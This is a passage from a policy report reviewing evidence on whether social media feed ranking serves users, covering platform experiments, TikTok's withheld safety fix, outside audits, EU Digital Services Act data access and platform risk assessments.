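The comparison also depends on how Facebook's usual algorithm ranked posts at the time. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science*, which had published the study, that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that they had already cautioned that a different version of the algorithm might produce different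 ones. Both sides can be right, because the experiment was a valid comparison of the two feeds in late 2020, but a regulator who wants to know about the feed in an ordinary month would need a log of every change the company made during the test.

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, the researchers found no effect on which party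 people said they supported.

Nature Asia reports that switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views. This helps explain the conflict with the Facebook study, which tested only that change. While the algorithm was on, it led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A chronological feed is therefore not a clean baseline if an algorithm helped choose the accounts in it. The comparison by Milli and colleagues has the same problem, which they acknowledge. The two conflicting studies also differ in platform, year and owner, so the accounts people followed may not be the whole explanation.

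A change in political attitudes doesn't show whether a feed benefited its users. Someone whose opinions on inflation or immigration change may be neither better nor worse off, and may endorse the change on reflection, like Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example. The X experiment gives good evidence that a feed can influence people in ways they did not ask for. That matters under the Digital Services Act, which treats negative effects on civic discourse as a systemic risk, but it doesn't show that the feed failed its users. The null result on Facebook doesn't show that the feed there served its users well, either.

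*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 consenting participants for ten days. The researchers' software used a large language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved those posts up or down. The version published in *Science* in 2025 reported that this changed participants' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw more of these posts also felt sadder and angrier straight away. The method is practical for outside testers because the software runs in participants' browsers and can change the ranking without the platform's help.

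It is less clear whether such feelings add up to lasting harm. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports another re-ranking experiment, which improved people's regard for their political opponents by 0.03 SD and slightly increased social trust, but produced no statistically significant change in well-being. Short surveys inside the feed showed no effects either. A feed could make someone briefly angry without changing how she rates her life a month later. Or there may be an effect on well-being that is too small for an experiment of that size to detect, but would still matter on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

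A two-month experiment on the social network Bluesky tested feeds with more diverse content. Northwestern University (2026) reports that these feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts while users enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that the toxic posts added little to their enjoyment. The feeds had modest effects on users' behaviour. Brady, one of the researchers, concludes that engagement ranking "shapes the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions". However, Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short time for behaviour to change.

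### Whether people use social media more than they want

The models of self-control in the theory section predict that some viewing gives the user no benefit. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying a randomly chosen group of US Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The main comparison covered about 1,700 people. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, part of which people spent with friends and family and part watching television alone. It raised their subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised views, and weeks after the experiment they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

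Before the experiment, the typical participant asked for about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. On the revealed-preference view, that sum measures how much Facebook benefits them. Yet those who gave it up felt slightly better, and afterwards they asked for less to do so again. Facebook may still have benefited them, since people can value news and contact with friends in ways that a question about happiness does not capture. But $100 a month is hard to accept as a reliable measure of that benefit when people lower the figure after a month without Facebook.

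The gain in well-being was small, and participants knew whether they had stopped using Facebook, which may have affected their answers. The comparison also left out people who wanted more than about $100 to stop, who may be the people who depend on Facebook most or benefit from it most. A later study by Allcott and colleagues followed about 35,000 users before the 2020 election and found smaller improvements in emotional state, 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

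Neither experiment isolates the effect of ranking. A user who deactivates her account loses notifications, comments from strangers and holiday photographs along with the engagement-ranked feed. The results put an upper limit on how much an average user could gain from a better feed only if the feed is the service's main problem. They provide little evidence about a feed that would leave people better off than having no account.

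*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates how much self-control problems contribute to social media use. The researchers followed about 2,000 Americans with Android phones, offering some of them money to cut their use of social media and similar apps for a few weeks and giving some a tool to limit their own future use. People given the tool used these apps about 16% less over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to and they could have set no limits. People without self-control problems have little reason to limit their future use. People who had been paid also used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. From these responses, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

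The 31% figure comes from fitting an economic model to the data, so it depends more on the model's assumptions than the 16% figure does. If it is about right, someone who spends an hour a day on social media would choose to spend about 41 minutes. She would still want more than two thirds of her current use, which also supports the defenders of engagement. But a platform that ranks by viewing time cannot distinguish those 41 minutes from the other 19 in its data.

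Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested whether toxic posts help hold people's attention. Their browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of users for six weeks. These users saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the platforms, and what they wrote became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity arouses curiosity and that higher engagement does not always mean greater welfare.

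This result conflicts with the re-ranking experiments, in which engagement barely fell. Moehring and colleagues conclude from other field studies that platforms can rank by alternative values with only "low to moderate" losses of measured engagement, and Facebook's cut to the weight of angry reactions did not visibly reduce engagement. One likely reason for the conflict is that hiding a post only removes it, while re-ranking replaces it with another that may be nearly as interesting. The platforms, the users and the definition of toxicity also differed. A company that tests only the removal of harmful posts could therefore overestimate how much engagement it would lose with a better feed.

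### What companies found in their own tests

Companies can run much larger and longer experiments than academics can. In 2022, Facebook's data scientists described one in which they sent a group of users far fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, but the loss disappeared over about a year, and these users ended up both more satisfied and more active than before. A team that had ended the test after two weeks would have concluded that fewer notifications were bad for the business.

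This supports the retention defence, since a company that waited long enough found that its interests coincided with its users'. It also shows that retention protects users only weakly in practice, because the company first had to tolerate months of disappointing numbers. The two interests may not coincide for other features. A change that got sleepless teenagers to put down their phones would probably reduce use in the second year as well as the second week.

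TikTok had less encouraging results when it tested a prompt to limit screen time, which appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. Average use fell from around 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or by 1.4%, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). The legal complaint that disclosed the figures alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue. In one document, a project manager described the feature's real goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", which the prompt could achieve with almost no effect on use.

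The TikTok result contrasts sharply with the 16% reduction in the study of phone users, though the groups and apps differed. Participants in that study chose their own limits in advance, when they could think about them, whereas TikTok's prompt interrupted people mid-session, when they were least likely to want to stop. An assessor who checks only whether a screen-time tool is available would give both designs the same credit.

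### Why short tests favour engagement

Large platforms may run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year, and many last only days or weeks. Moehring and colleagues give several reasons why tests are so short. Investors look at quarterly growth, a product team needs at least a year to learn what keeps people on a service for a year, and early results that look bad make it risky to continue. Well-being also changes more slowly than engagement, so a short test captures most of the engagement gain from a more compelling feed but little of the harm to well-being.

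Statistics make the bias worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a platform makes 50 changes to its feed in a year. Each raises viewing time by 0.2% and lowers users' well-being by 0.002 SD. The platform can detect the extra viewing because it has data on everyone, but it measures well-being by survey. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), it would need the following numbers of survey answers:

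| | One change | All 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | +0.2% | +10.5% |
| Well-being | −0.002 SD | −0.1 SD |
| Answers needed in each group to detect the loss | 3.9 million | 1,600 |

No team would collect 3.9 million answers to test one change, so none of the 50 tests would detect the harm and every change would pass. By the end of the year, users would have lost about as much well-being as people gained by leaving Facebook for four weeks.

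A long-running control group, or holdout, solves this problem. The platform exempts a random group of users from all of the year's changes and compares them with everyone else at the end of the year. In the example, it would need only 1,600 answers from each group to detect the loss. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 17,400 answers from each group, fewer than one in 2,500 users of a platform at the Digital Services Act's 45-million threshold. Many platforms already maintain holdouts for their own purposes. Meta has published results from users who saw no advertisements for years, and Twitter has published results from users without a personalised feed.

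### What the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes

Moehring and colleagues want holdouts of at least twelve months to be mandatory and continuous, with a new group every year. Platforms would have to report, at a minimum, how many people in each group still use the service daily at intervals such as one, six and twelve months, what they say about their experiences in surveys or interviews, and how the groups compare on measures of harm or benefit such as well-being. Platforms would publish the combined results but would not have to disclose individual design changes, which protects trade secrets and lets each company decide how to improve its feed. The aim is what the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025) calls long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match what users want when they think ahead.

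The proposal includes an annual independent audit, because a company can easily spoil a holdout. If it stops retraining the models that serve the control group, that group's feed will get worse, and the year's changes will look good by comparison. An auditor would need to examine both feeds and check that the groups contain similar people. The report also recommends oversampling minors and the heaviest users, such as the top 1% or 0.1%, because they may be at greater risk of harm.

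A year-long holdout experiment would be the most direct test of proxy failure yet proposed for regular use. If engagement rises in the main group while satisfaction or well-being falls relative to the holdout group, engagement has failed as a proxy for user benefit over that year. The test doesn't require anyone to find a software fault or agree on which videos are harmful.

However, a holdout that compares this year's feed with last year's would miss some failures. If last year's feed already kept people up at night and the company changed nothing, the two groups would be equally tired and the test would find no difference. To judge the objective itself, a platform would need to rank another group's feed by something else, such as predicted answers to a survey the next morning. The holdouts without advertising and those without personalisation show that companies can maintain such a group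 for years.

The main feed can also affect what the control group sees. If it gives quarrelsome posts more reach, publishers will produce more of them, and some will appear in the control group's feeds too. The experiment would then understate the harm and largely miss the shift towards negative posts that publishers and political parties described to Facebook. The surveys are more informative than the count of daily users, because users with few alternatives tend to stay regardless, but they are also easier for a company to bias through its choice of wording.

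### TikTok's control group

Withholding a safeguard from a control group can harm the users in it. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop users from getting long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. That December it announced that it was testing ways to do this, but not that it would keep 10% of US users, or about 15 million people, on the old version. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal complain about this omission in a letter to the company (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

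Bloomberg revealed the control group in August 2026, drawing on a confidential company review from March 2023 that remains under court seal. The review concerned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York whose account TikTok's system randomly assigned to the control group on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month. According to Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, the reviewers wrote that the safeguard "did not take effect on this user by design". They described the decision about how many users to affect as "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people using the app each day.

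TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* (2026) reports that they found 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles without breaking any rule, and almost 10% did break the rules. Enforcing TikTok's rules perfectly would have removed about 750 videos and left about 5,500 on these themes. The harm the safeguard addressed came from repetition, so the company could reduce it only by changing what the feed recommended.

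One case cannot show that the safeguard would have saved him. It may not have worked well for anyone. Martin reports that in November 2026 the Commission called TikTok's techniques for diversifying the feed ineffective. The experiment could have shown whether the safeguard worked on average, because TikTok had assigned people at random and could compare how often each group saw such runs of videos. The senators asked for this result, the number of minors in each group, and every metric the company used. They also asked why the control group included minors at all, as Reddick (2026) notes in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*.

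TikTok says that the 2022 test was routine, that it has since refined its testing, and that it is deeply committed to users' safety, especially that of teenagers. Control groups are common, and a company has to test its safeguards to know whether they work. But the size of this control group is hard to justify on safety grounds. If 2% of users would normally get stuck in a run of harmful videos and the safeguard cut this to 1%, TikTok would need only about 2,300 users in each group to detect the difference. It would need millions to detect a very small change in how many people open the app. If 60% of users open it on a given day, a control group of 15 million can reveal a change of about 0.04 percentage points, and one of 1.5 million a change of about 0.11 points. A group of 15 million makes sense mainly for measuring how much the safeguard reduces engagement, which fits the explanation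 in the review.

The reviewers recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and shortening the test from as much as a year to seven days. They noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million people in the United States without the safeguard. A former TikTok safety team leader, who did not know of the test at the time, told Bloomberg that it should also have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. In October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added allegations of secret experiments on teenagers to the state's lawsuit against TikTok, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

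The Knight-Georgetown proposal, which came out more than a year before Bloomberg's report, has an exception for such cases. Platforms may give the holdout group any change specifically intended to prevent direct and immediate harm, provided that it doesn't increase engagement or revenue. The proposal's examples are changes meant to reduce suicidal thoughts or to avoid making eating disorders worse. TikTok's safeguard would probably have qualified. The exception is optional, though, and a regulator who adopted the scheme would do better to require platforms to give the holdout group these safeguards. Comparisons with the holdout group would then no longer show whether a safeguard works. Companies would have to establish that beforehand, in short tests on a few thousand consenting adults, with exposure to harmful runs of videos as the main outcome.

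TikTok ran its experiment in the United States, before the Digital Services Act applied to it. A platform that ran the same experiment in the EU today would have to explain how withholding a mitigation measure from a tenth of its users is consistent with Article 35, which requires such measures to be "effective".

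## Evidence gathered from outside: test accounts, donated data and user surveys

Most researchers outside the platforms cannot assign users to a different ranking, and they rarely see the ranking scores. They can create test accounts and record what the feed shows, collect viewing records from volunteers, or survey users about their experiences.

### How researchers train a test account

A test account, or sock puppet, is a program that operates a browser as a person would. It watches videos of one kind until the platform infers an interest, then records the recommendations. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, built 100,000 of them. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds apiece, and collected its homepage recommendations. It then opened a starting video and followed the top "up next" recommendation for up to 20 steps,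 as YouTube's autoplay would.

To count partisan videos, the researchers needed a score for each one. They looked at who had tweeted about the video, and counted how many well-known liberals (L) and conservatives (C) those people followed:

slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

If the counts are 90 conservatives and 10 liberals, the slant is +0.8, which is above +0.6, so the video is labelled "right". The score describes a video's audience on Twitter more than its content. A video mocking a conservative politician would be labelled "right" if mostly conservatives had tweeted about it, even to complain.

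Homepages leaned towards the politics of the videos each account had watched. The median slant was −0.25 for accounts trained on left-wing videos, −0.04 for centrist ones and +0.29 for right-wing ones. The starting videos were split evenly among five categories, so 20% were right-wing. After 20 recommendations, the right-wing share had grown by a factor of 1.37 for the right-wing accounts, to about 27%, and the left-wing share had grown by a factor of 1.32 for the left-wing accounts.

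The 2022 preprint concluded that the recommendations also became more radical. Among right-wing videos shown to right-wing accounts, the average slant rose from 0.78 to 0.83 along the recommendation trail. The published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), instead reported no meaningful increase in extremity. But it found that a growing proportion of recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

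The change shows a problem with very large audits, in which almost any difference is statistically significant. When centrist and centre-right accounts started from centrist videos, the distributions of political slant in their recommendations differed by at most two percentage points, yet the difference was statistically significant by the usual test.

### What a viewer would have watched anyway

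A test account that follows every recommendation can show where the recommendations lead, but not what a real viewer would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

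For each real person's viewing history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed simple rules: play the top "up next" video, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. If these three watched more partisan videos than the account that kept copying the person, the recommender was pushing towards partisanship.

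They ended up with less, though the gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap for the "up next" account by about 0.003 on the study's partisanship scale, so 20 extra videos would widen it by 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence.

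The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines. Suppose partisan videos make up 10% of recommendations to a centrist account and 27% of recommendations to a partisan account. Suppose also that the partisan account copied its history from a real person who would choose partisan videos 50% of the time. The partisan account's feed then has 17 percentage points more partisan content than the centrist account's, but 23 points less than the person would choose.

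The accounts also differ from people in what they watch and how they choose. Haroon and colleagues trained theirs only on political videos of a single leaning, while far-right viewing dominated only about 1% of the histories in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' sample. Real viewers also choose among the videos they are offered. If 3 of 30 sidebar videos are partisan, an account that picks at random will play one of them 10% of the time, but an enthusiast may pick one every time. Neither study reproduces the case where a recommender offers a few such videos and the viewer looks for them.

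Another weakness of the counterfactual design is that it treats the real person's viewing as a measure of their own preferences, even though that viewing came after years of YouTube recommendations. If the feed had gradually changed what someone wanted, as with Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, the change would count as the person's own preference, and the feed would look moderate by comparison. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change.

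A second experiment in the same paper tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a viewer's habits do. Accounts with a far-right viewing history started watching the videos in a moderate user's history. After roughly 30 to 40 of these, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history. So a viewer can leave a subject behind only by consistently watching other videos while the homepage keeps suggesting the old subject.

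Both studies measure political slant, so they would not show whether a viewer was glad to have watched a partisan documentary or regretted watching three hours of harmless cooking videos.

### Test accounts on TikTok

TikTok plays one video after another, so the user's main decision is how long to stay on each. A test account that accepts every recommendation therefore behaves more like an ordinary user there than on YouTube. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies that used test accounts which posed as children and showed an interest in videos about mental health.

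In the 2023 study, after five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to such accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as Amnesty's comparison accounts received. The comparison separates the feed's response to an interest from the general supply of sad videos on TikTok. In 2025, Amnesty ran three accounts by hand in France. According to Dittmer's summary of the research, an account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

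TikTok disputes such findings and points to its content rules and the tools it gives users. Amnesty's three test accounts show that TikTok can produce such feeds, but not how often real teenagers get them, since a teenager may watch one sad video and skip the next. TikTok's own review of Chase Nasca's account shows that at least one teenager received a feed much like the ones Amnesty recorded, and that most of it broke none of TikTok's rules.

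Test accounts are especially useful to regulators because they work without the platform's cooperation and without exposing a real child to harmful content. The Commission ran its own tests on TikTok before issuing the November charges, which Dittmer says closely echo Amnesty's research.

### What donated viewing records add

Volunteers who install a browser extension let researchers see what real people watch. Chen and colleagues used this method for a report to the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism. Of their 915 participants, 9.2% watched at least one video from an extremist channel, but such channels accounted for less than 1% of the recommendations people followed, according to Haroon and colleagues.

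In the version of their study published in 2023, Chen and colleagues found that about 0.6% of the 1,181 participants, roughly seven people, accounted for 80% of the group's total time on extremist channels. A sample of a few hundred might include only one or two such viewers. Even an estimate based on seven is fragile, because two more heavy viewers could change it substantially.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes that viewers of extreme content in this research tended to subscribe to the channels that supply it, and that viewing it was associated with hostile attitudes towards women. It adds that recommendations may still have introduced people to those channels. Data that start after someone has subscribed cannot show whether this happened.

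For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla came closer to measuring user benefit by asking people about videos they wished they had not watched. 37,380 volunteers installed an extension with a button for reporting them. They sent 3,362 reports, about one for every eleven volunteers, and 71% of the reported videos had come from recommendations.

That last figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate that YouTube's algorithm recommends almost 70% of what people watch there. If so, recommended videos would account for about 70% of the regrets even if they were no worse than other videos. Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, though this is partly because people who search usually know what they want.

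Volunteers for a project about regret are probably more critical of YouTube than most users, which would raise the number of reports. Many may also have forgotten about the button, which would lower it. The study therefore cannot show how common regret is, but it is more informative about the kind of video people regret. Mozilla's reviewers judged that only about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or should not have been recommended under them, so a content moderation check would have passed nearly all the rest.

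Mozilla's second study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), tested whether users can correct the feed by stating what they don't want. Its 22,722 volunteers got a button to reject a video, and the extension randomly determined which of YouTube's own controls the button activated. For a control group, it activated none. Mozilla then compared how often each group received recommendations similar to the rejected videos:

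| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |

Because Mozilla assigned the controls at random, the volunteers' attitudes cannot easily explain why some controls worked better than others. The "not interested" control, the most direct way for users to state their view of a video, had the smallest effect. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This is a fair reason not to block a topic, but a reduction of 11% falls far short of that. A regulator could use Mozilla's method to test whether stated preferences have the lasting impact that the Commission's guidelines on minors recommend.

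### Asking people about their experiences

Viewing records show what people did, and researchers have to ask them whether it was any good. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, follows a nationally representative panel of 1,965 people. It asks them, for each platform they use, whether they have recently:

- experienced something that affected them negatively;
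- seen content they considered bad for the world;
- learned something useful;
- felt meaningfully connected with another person or a community.

The last two questions are unusual because they ask about benefits. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports that in the January 2025 wave, social media use was falling, negative experiences were mostly steady, and positive ones were becoming more common on some platforms.

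It is hard to say whether this means that feeds improved. People who dislike a platform may leave it and no longer be counted among its users, which improves its results even if the feed hasn't changed. The news also affects what people report. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that people in one wave complained about a controversy in women's college basketball, and that a year later the most common new topic was the war in Gaza. The analysis reasonably takes this as a sign that people answer the questions sensibly, but it also means that the effects of bad news can be mistaken for a problem with the ranking system.

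Comparing platforms in the same month largely avoids the problem of news, but the results then depend on how much people use each platform. Suppose that on two platforms, one post in 1,000 upsets the person who sees it. Someone who sees 100 posts a month on the first platform has about a 10% chance of at least one upsetting experience, while someone who sees 1,000 on the second has a 63% chance. The second platform would look more than six times as harmful only because people use it more. That may be the right conclusion if ranking by engagement caused the heavier use, but the survey cannot show whether it did.

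Sample size also limits what such a survey can detect. If 30% of the panel uses a platform, the results for that platform come from about 590 people. If 20% of them report a harmful experience, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the survey would often miss a rise to 24%. On a platform with 45 million users, that rise would mean 1.8 million more people with a harmful experience. A platform could ask 100,000 of its users the same questions at little cost.

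Teenagers need their own surveys. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out that research on online harm rarely allows comparisons between platforms and lacks a standard measure suitable for public health monitoring. They introduce such a measure, using a nationally representative survey. Pew Research Center (2026) has also compared teenagers' experiences across several sites. If such surveys were repeated every year with the same questions, regulators could use them to decide where to look first. The surveys could not establish whether the feed caused the harm, because teenagers can also be harmed on a platform in other ways, such as by a cruel message from a classmate.

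### What Article 40 offers researchers

Researchers who use test accounts, donated records and surveys lack the platform's own data on how it ranked each item and why, which would let them connect the three kinds of evidence. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For data that only the platform holds, a national regulator must first vet them and approve the request.

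Platforms themselves decide whether to accept applications for public data. By their own figures, TikTok and YouTube accepted about a third of applications in the second half of 2024, while in the first half of 2025 TikTok accepted 76% and YouTube 61%. Even excellent access to public posts would not reveal how a feed scores and ranks them.

Vetted researchers have been able to request platform data on recommendations and algorithms since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, lists personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation among the data they can request. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own experiments, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Outsiders could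 use such data to check whether ranking scores agree with what users say about the same items.

Researchers had filed 49 applications for vetted access to platform data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). By mid-September, nearly eleven months after the route opened, regulators had still approved none, by Bruns's account of the talk. The route had therefore produced no research on ranking objectives or anything else. Successful applications should appear on a public portal, which will show whether any of them concerns what a feed maximises.

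In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected request to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the first day, and the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026, about 80 working days later. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

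The request failed on five of seven criteria. The applicants had not shown that they were independent of commercial interests, could keep the data secure, or needed all the data for the periods they named. They did work at a university, but failed to prove it because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve the university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start. That advice will favour large universities. The queue is also long, since Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, is responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

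A data request about ranking faces two more obstacles. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says the research must contribute to understanding systemic risk in the EU or assessing measures against it. A researcher who only wants to know whether a feed serves its users would have to connect the question to a listed harm, such as damage to mental well-being. The data must also be necessary and proportionate, which is difficult to show for records the researcher has never seen. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data to help researchers with this, but Bruns notes that these remain "underdeveloped and highly superficial". EU rules on vetted access still allow researchers to request data that the catalogues leave out.

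A researcher could still keep the request fairly modest by asking for data on 5,000 randomly chosen users. For each user, the data would include the ranking scores of 20 items they had seen and their answers when the platform asked whether those items were worth their time. These 100,000 pairs would be enough to examine the highest-ranked items separately. But Article 40 covers only data that a platform already holds, so the researcher cannot obtain the answers if the platform never asked the question.

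## What platforms report in their own risk assessments

The yearly risk assessments under Article 34 could make public some of the internal evidence that outside researchers lack. Companies published the first round between November 2024 and January 2025, and it included assessments from both 2023 and 2024. A second round followed in late 2025 and a third in late November 2026, though some of the 2026 documents were still missing on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive*, which stores copies of the reports and tracks later changes, has reports from 2023 to 2025 for YouTube and TikTok but none from 2023 for Facebook.

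### How a platform rates a risk

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) sets out a six-step method for YouTube and four other services. The company starts from 42 "risk statements", each describing a possible harm. For each statement, it identifies what could cause the harm and what data it needs, then rates how severe and probable the harm would be without any safeguards, which gives the inherent risk. Next it rates its safeguards, such as content rules and product features, to get the residual risk. Finally, it compiles a list of safeguards and reports the results. TikTok and X also rate risks before and after safeguards.

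Suppose a platform scores a harm 4 out of 5 for severity and 4 out of 5 for probability. It multiplies these to get an inherent risk of 16 out of 25, which it calls high. Its staff then judge that safeguards reduce the probability to 3, so the residual risk is 12, or medium. The rating falls even though nobody has observed a change in users' lives. Google points out that inherent risk "does not reflect actual risk on the service", because it launches its services with safeguards in place.

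Comparing the two ratings is also the wrong way to detect proxy failure. Inherent risk describes the service without its safeguards, and residual risk describes it with them. The ranking objective is the same in both cases unless the company counts a new objective as a safeguard, which Article 35 would allow. The experiments described earlier compared feeds that ranked posts differently, but this method does not require that comparison.

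Readers cannot check the ratings either. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), finds that platforms generally list their criteria for severity but do not explain what level of risk they consider acceptable or which measurements they used to rate each risk. X, for example, sorts residual risks into three tiers without disclosing how it decides which tier a risk belongs in.

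### Facebook: risks arranged by content policy

Meta organises Facebook's assessment around the problems its internal teams already handle. Its first published report had 19 problem areas, and the 2025 report has 22, which Meta maps onto eight systemic risks. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) finds that this arrangement suits the company's structure but does not clearly link product design to risk. The arrangement has no obvious place for posts that provoke many angry comments without breaking a rule.

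Meta treats physical and mental well-being as a concern spanning several risk areas. As a result, its first report contains little about overuse. The term "problematic use" appears once in 95 pages, as background to a safeguard, according to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025).

According to *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the civil liberties group Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, Meta acknowledges that recommender systems influence risk but provides no data on what its ranking amplifies. The review finds that platforms in general mention engagement optimisation in abstract terms and rarely examine it as a main cause of harm. Facebook staff had been more specific in 2018, when they warned that the ranking gave publishers an incentive to provoke people. In July 2026 the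 European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had failed to consider design features such as highly personalised recommendations and autoplay (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*).

Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* describes Facebook's and Instagram's first published reports as essentially identical, word for word. The two platforms differ in their formats and users, so an assessment of their ranking systems would probably have found some differences between them.

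The changes from year to year mostly concern content policy. Bernard's *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (2025) notes that Meta renamed its "hate speech" category "hateful conduct" in the 2025 report, after relaxing the policy. Meta added that it had assessed the risks of this change beforehand. Scott and Jahangir report that Meta wrote in 2026 that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. Repeating Mozilla's button experiment on teenagers' Facebook accounts could test part of that claim.

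### YouTube: behavioural addiction in children

Google's 2025 report covers recommender systems in a chapter on "delivering reliable information", alongside misleading information and elections, and presents them mainly as a safeguard. In the first round of assessments, however, YouTube named the possibility that its service stimulates behavioural addictions in children. It was the only platform in the Coordination Group's review to assess addictive design explicitly.

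The 2025 wording refers to the risk that YouTube's "interface, design, or features" have this effect on minors. That could include the ranking, but the statement does not mention watch time or predicted satisfaction. It also leaves out adults, including those who stay up late watching and regret it.

In the first round, YouTube's safeguards were reminders to take a break or go to bed, and switching off autoplay in supervised accounts and the YouTube Kids app. The 2025 report says the reminders are on by default for everyone under 18. It also lists a timer in YouTube Kids, recommendations of high-quality content, and limits on repeated recommendations of certain videos, such as those that idealise particular body types.

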